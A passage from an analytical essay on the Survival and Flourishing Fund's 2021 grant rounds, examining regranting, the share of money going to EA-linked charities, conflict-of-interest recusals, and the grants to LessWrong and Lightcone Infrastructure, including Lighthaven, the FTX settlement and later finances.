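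A veto that actually blocked grants would create the opposite problem, because one person's mistake could stop a good project. If each of six people had an independent 10% chance of wrongly seeing harm in a good project, about 47% of good projects would be vetoed. SFF wanted to fund unusual projects that most people would misjudge, so it had good reason to prefer the risk of funding a harmful project to the risk of blocking a good one. Whether that preference was right for the AI Objectives Institute depends on how much harm the institute could have done, and Mowshowitz and the recommender who funded it evidently disagreed about that.

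### Regranting

Two EA funds received money to give away again, the Long-Term Future Fund in both rounds and the EA Infrastructure Fund in the second.

The main argument for regranting is that these funds can make grants too small to be worth SFF's time. *July 2021* (Bergal, Habryka and colleagues, 2021) covers 18 grants by the Long-Term Future Fund, worth $982,469 in all. At least half were for less than $28,000, while the smallest grant in SFF's second round was $34,000. One Long-Term Future Fund grant paid $1,571 for someone to attend a two-week summer school on science diplomacy. Another gave $3,500 to a philosopher working on the idea that we live in a simulation. Even if SFF's recommenders had heard of these people, it would have made no sense to spend an afternoon on each.

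Mowshowitz wasn't convinced. He disliked funding other grantmakers, especially ones that shouldn't have had trouble raising money and might choose less well than SFF. He worried about self-dealing and about several funders counting the same good work as their own. He also thought that people learn to seek grants when there is a steady supply of small ones. He liked some of the work the Long-Term Future Fund had paid for, such as John Wentworth's AI alignment research. Most of the fund's other choices seemed reasonable to him, which made him wonder whether it had been aiming to seem reasonable.

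Between November 2020 and July 2021, the Long-Term Future Fund gave about $730,000 of its $2.6 million to groups that SFF also funded directly in 2021, including Krueger's group, GovAI, the Legal Priorities Project and AI Safety Camp. The fund gave Krueger $200,000 and arranged to receive the first $120,000 of any SFF grant to him. That was a sensible way to share a cost, but it makes the totals harder to interpret. Habryka helped run the Long-Term Future Fund and was a recommender in both SFF rounds. The published tables don't show how either panel treated his dual role when it voted on conflicts of interest.

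Still, more than 70% of the fund's money went to people and groups that SFF didn't support directly, and the argument from size holds up well for those grants.

The Long-Term Future Fund had asked SFF for $1 million to $1.5 million in the first round and got $675,000. Six months later it got $1,417,000, about what it had spent in all of 2020. The fund was growing quickly, so it may well have been able to use the money. But the increase also fits Mowshowitz's picture of a panel that had more money than ideas for spending it, and for which a regranting fund was a convenient place to put the rest.

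He was more critical of the $699,000 grant to the EA Infrastructure Fund, which he called overkill and "a kind of giving up". One of his own questions had led to the grant by clearing things up for another recommender, who then decided to fund it at that level. He acknowledged that the fund might be very good at finding individuals to support, which he thought better than supporting organisations, but said he would have to look more closely to know.

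### How much went to EA groups

Mowshowitz wrote that most of the second round's money went to organisations with explicit EA branding in their application titles, and he counted Lightcone Infrastructure among them. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's table omits those titles but lists the charity that received each grant, which allows a rough check of his claim.

| Recipient | Receiving charity | Amount |
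|---|---|---|
| Long-Term Future Fund | Centre for Effective Altruism | $1,417,000 |
| Center on Long-Term Risk | Effective Altruism Foundation | $1,218,000 |
| Alpenglow | Centre for Effective Altruism | $885,000 |
| EA Infrastructure Fund | Centre for Effective Altruism USA | $699,000 |
| GovAI | Centre for Effective Altruism | $591,000 |
| **Subtotal** | | **$4,810,000 (50.1%)** |
| Lightcone Infrastructure | Center for Applied Rationality | $880,000 |
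| **Total with Lightcone** | | **$5,690,000 (59.2%)** |

So he was right if Lightcone counts. Without it, the EA share passes half by about $5,500.

The measure is fragile, though. GovAI's first-round grant went through BERI, and if its second-round grant had too, the share without Lightcone would be 44%. ALLFED isn't in the table because its money went through a charity with no EA in its name. But the Centre for Effective Altruism had funded some of ALLFED's earlier work on cost-effectiveness, and including ALLFED would bring the total with Lightcone to 69%.

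In the first round, the same method gives only 18%, or 29% with LessWrong. Some of the rise in the second round comes from GovAI's change of charity. Much more comes from the larger grant to the Long-Term Future Fund and from grants to the Center on Long-Term Risk and the EA Infrastructure Fund, neither of which received anything in the first round.

Mowshowitz's deeper complaint was that EA reputations and ways of thinking shaped the decisions, and counting charities can't show whether they did. His best evidence is how the panel discussed projects whose product was money or influence. He was generally uneasy about these because people can easily persuade themselves that the world needs them to have more of both. He thought Alpenglow had a solid case that it was helping useful people get heard in government, but that SFF had paid more than its fair share.

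Two other applicants wanted to persuade rich people to pledge money to good causes, one focusing on company founders and the other on heirs. Mowshowitz found both plans deeply wrong and expected them to attract people who wanted power for themselves. The panel funded neither, but by his account it based that decision on a calculation of the likely return, and most of the other panelists didn't share his moral objection. In the first round, a different panel had recommended $291,000 for Generation Pledge, which asks heirs to commit part of their inheritance to charity.

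## The grants to LessWrong and Lightcone Infrastructure

LessWrong is a discussion site about reasoning and, increasingly, AI. The original site had fallen into neglect by 2017, when Oliver Habryka founded a team to revive it. The team also runs the AI Alignment Forum, where researchers discuss how to make AI do what people want. In 2021 the team made its own decisions but was legally part of the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), a charity in Berkeley that runs workshops on reasoning.

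The two largest grants of the first round were $1,207,000 to CFAR and $1,055,000 to LessWrong. The Survival and Flourishing Fund lists both as general support from Tallinn, with CFAR as the receiving charity. CFAR therefore received 23% of the round's money and could spend a little over half of that share on its own work.

It isn't clear why CFAR got more. In 2020 Open Philanthropy, a large funder of EA causes, surveyed people who it thought were doing good work in fields such as AI safety, and asked what had helped them. It gave more weight to the people whose work it valued most, and compared the results with each organisation's budget. Lightcone Infrastructure's *(The) Lightcone is nothing without its people*, a fundraising appeal from late 2024, gives some of the results. A point of impact cost $46 at LessWrong and $273 at CFAR, which makes LessWrong look about six times as cost-effective.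 But these figures are averages over past spending, so they don't show what another million dollars would have done for either organisation.

### A new name for the same team

On October 1, 2021, the team announced that it was becoming Lightcone Infrastructure and that the website would be one of several projects, according to LessWrong's *Lightcone Infrastructure* (2021). Habryka had spent the past year widening the team's work because he no longer thought running a good website was enough to make much difference to humanity's long-term future.

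The plans were mostly to bring people together in person. After a year of pandemic lockdowns, users kept telling the team that they needed collaborators and detailed feedback, which new website features could do little to provide. In its announcement, Lightcone Infrastructure advertised for someone to join a new campus team in the San Francisco Bay Area and invited pitches from anyone who wanted to build a campus for 1,000 people. It also wanted an engineer for LessWrong and another for the S-process app. Pay would be 30% below what a person could earn in industry, and the team expected salaries to start at $150,000 plus healthcare.

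In the second round, Lightcone received $880,000, enough to pay five or six people the starting salary for a year. The Casey and Family Foundation gave $500,000 and Tallinn gave $380,000. Lightcone's name and scope were new, but Habryka still led the same staff, and CFAR still took the money on their behalf. The grants from the two rounds total $1,935,000, or 10% of everything SFF recommended in 2021, and only the Long-Term Future Fund received more.

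The job advertisement for the S-process engineer also shows how close Lightcone was to SFF. Lightcone applied for money in a round where its leader, Habryka, was a recommender and its own software divided the budget. There is no sign that anyone manipulated the software, but the conflict-of-interest rule covered only Habryka's role as a recommender.

### Who could fund Lightcone

Recommenders declared their conflicts of interest before the vote at the first meeting, and they voted again if a new conflict came up later. A recommender with a conflict could not fund the applicant and had to stay out of the discussion except to answer questions.

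This ruled out Habryka, as well as Mowshowitz, who believed that his recusal had cost Lightcone money. That left at most four of the six recommenders: Beth Barnes and three people whose names SFF hasn't published.

Losing two supporters could easily defeat an application in a committee that needed a majority of all its members. It matters less when one enthusiastic recommender is enough. In the earlier example, if Rosa and Tom have the same views and a conflict of interest stops Tom from funding A, Rosa makes up the difference and A still gets $100,000.

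Recusal loses an applicant a lot of money when the recommender who drops out is unusually keen on it. If Tom values only A, then A gets $200,000 if he takes part and $50,000 if he recuses himself, because his money goes back to the funders and Rosa divides hers alone.

The effect is simpler when there is money to spare, as there was in the second round. Rosa values a dollar held back half as much as A's first dollar, so she funds A up to $100,000, as before. Tom values it a quarter as much, so he would fund A up to $150,000. If Tom can't take part, A loses $50,000. Adding a third recommender who agreed with Rosa or disliked A wouldn't change this.

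So Mowshowitz was right if he would have funded Lightcone further than anyone still allowed to fund it, which is plausible given how highly he rated it. The same goes for Habryka, but the rule is meant to prevent people from funding themselves.

The public record doesn't show who backed the grant. At least one of the remaining recommenders presumably thought well of Lightcone, but the funders could also adjust the final amounts, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund doesn't publish the unadjusted figures. The split between the grant's two funders is also weak evidence. Each of the other two funders made a single grant, and Tallinn topped up both, which looks more like a convenient way to divide the cost than a sign of special enthusiasm. Whoever backed Lightcone could settle the question, since recommenders are free to publish their own inputs.

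Lightcone Infrastructure estimated in 2024 that about half of SFF's recommenders over the years had been recused from funding it, because Tallinn tends to choose people who are friends with Lightcone's staff. It says these recusals have substantially reduced its funding. The loss was probably larger in later rounds than in 2021, since recommenders who run out of money can't as easily make up for others' recusals.

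The rule also had the side effect of excluding the recommenders who knew Lightcone best, which was a drawback in a round that relied so much on reputation. Letting them answer questions helps, though a friend of the applicant isn't an ideal source.

### Mowshowitz and Shah on helping your own community

Mowshowitz's argument for Lightcone was that it removes small obstacles for people doing valuable work. The gains can be large. If an office and practical help saved each of 100 researchers 5% of their time, that would be worth as much as five more researchers, and nobody would have to find or train them.

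Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher at DeepMind, objected that this fits a pattern Mowshowitz distrusts elsewhere, in which people fund others like themselves. Mowshowitz had complained that EA insiders favour people they know, but he was now arguing for more resources for a community he belonged to. Shah had previously credited the team's work, writing in 2020 that the Alignment Forum improved the field's teaching materials "from 0.1 to 3 out of 10".

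Shah has a point, but similarity alone doesn't make a grant bad, since anyone who finds a group's work valuable will probably resemble its members in some way. A grant should be judged by whether outsiders can benefit too, and whether there is any check on the insiders' opinion of each other. Anyone can read LessWrong, and a stranger with a good argument can find an audience there. Shah's objection is stronger against the office Lightcone added in 2021, because someone has to decide who gets a desk.

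Mowshowitz has since ranked Lightcone first among the charities he recommends. He discloses that he is on CFAR's board, publishes on LessWrong and has known everyone involved for a long time.

### What the 2021 money paid for

Between 2020 and early 2023, the team spent about $2.3 million a year, not counting construction. At that rate, the two SFF grants covered about ten months of expenses. The grants were for general support, so nobody can trace them to particular projects. When they came, the team was running LessWrong and starting its in-person work.

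Open Philanthropy's second survey, in 2023, covers roughly this period. LessWrong received about 40 mentions, not counting those for the writing of Eliezer Yudkowsky, its best-known author. Lightcone's other work received about 15, though the newer projects had had less time to help anyone. The careers charity 80,000 Hours received 125 on a budget of about $6 million a year, and Lightcone received slightly more mentions per dollar. The survey went to people who had stayed in the field and were doing well, so it was poorly suited to finding harm.

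An extra dollar of funding may have achieved much less than the average one. LessWrong's users write most of its content for free, and some of them doubt that new features improve the site. Habryka replied to one such reader in 2024 that without steady development the site would probably die within three or four years. He pointed out that the original LessWrong had moderators and working servers but declined anyway, partly because it never adapted to mobile phones. This is a good reason to keep some developers, but it doesn't show how many the site needs.

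### The offices, Lighthaven and FTX

Lightcone Infrastructure ran shared offices in Berkeley during 2022 and early 2023, and announced their closure on March 14, 2023. By then it had bought a hotel, the Rose Garden Inn, for $16.5 million. It spent about $6 million renovating the hotel into Lighthaven, a campus of seven buildings for conferences and residential programmes, which opened for general bookings on September 30, 2023. Lightcone Infrastructure's *the lighthaven campus is open for bookings* suggests a typical price of $100 to $250 per person per day.

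The purchase and renovation of Lighthaven cost more than eleven times as much as SFF's two 2021 grants combined, so those grants can't have paid for much of it.

Lightcone had expanded when money was easy to get. One of its main funders was the FTX Future Fund, the charitable arm of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. The Future Fund never paid for Lighthaven directly, but it encouraged Lightcone to grow fast. FTX collapsed in November 2022, and its bankruptcy estate later sued to recover the money. Lightcone settled for $1.7 million, about half of what it had received, and spent another 15% on legal fees. By these proportions, the Future Fund had given it roughly $3.4 million, and Lightcone kept a little over a third.

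Tallinn and SFF's parent organisation provided the $1.7 million for the settlement. In return, Tallinn would pay only half of any future grant SFF recommended for Lightcone until he had withheld $1.29 million, which would take about $2.6 million in recommendations. The other $410,000 was in effect a gift.

Open Philanthropy also stopped funding Lightcone, after its own main donors decided to withdraw from rationality community building. In 2023, Lightcone cut its spending from $8 million a year to $3 million. Vitalik Buterin, who co-created Ethereum, and McCaleb each gave it $1 million that year. McCaleb had given LessWrong and Lightcone nothing in either of SFF's 2021 rounds, and his 2023 gift was twice what he had spent on the two rounds combined.

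### Finances in 2025 and 2026

Lighthaven's income has grown quickly, but so have its costs:

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $1.8 million | $3.2 million |
| Running costs | $1.6 million | $2.6 million |
| Interest | $1.0 million | $1.0 million |
| Shortfall | $0.8 million | $0.4 million |

Lightcone owes the interest for each year. It couldn't pay the 2024 interest on time and put it off until 2025, when new money from SFF and the EA Infrastructure Fund helped cover it. Lightcone had never applied to the EA Infrastructure Fund before then, because Habryka helped run its sister fund, the Long-Term Future Fund.

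The revenue partly answers Shah's objection, since customers are paying for what they get. Lightcone charged organisations it already knew a price halfway between its extra cost and the most the customer said an event there was worth. On average, customers put that value at about twice the cost. But many of them belong to the same community and are funded by donations themselves, so this isn't an independent test.

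LessWrong and the other projects needed about $1.7 million in donations in 2025. Lighthaven's shortfall and the late interest payment brought the total to $3.1 million, and donors gave almost exactly that. Some of the money paid for work nobody had planned in 2021, such as building the website for *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of how advanced AI might arrive.

In December 2025, Lightcone began raising funds for 2026 with less than a month's money in the bank. It needed about $2 million to continue as before. If it couldn't raise $1.4 million, Habryka expected to shut it down and sell Lighthaven. SFF offered to add 12.5% to the first $2.6 million of donations, for a maximum of $325,000. The rate would have been 25% without the FTX advance.

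Lightcone Infrastructure's *Our 2026 Fundraiser* shows $1,457,155 raised through one donation platform, just above the amount Lightcone needed to stay open. Donors could also give in other ways, so the total may be higher.
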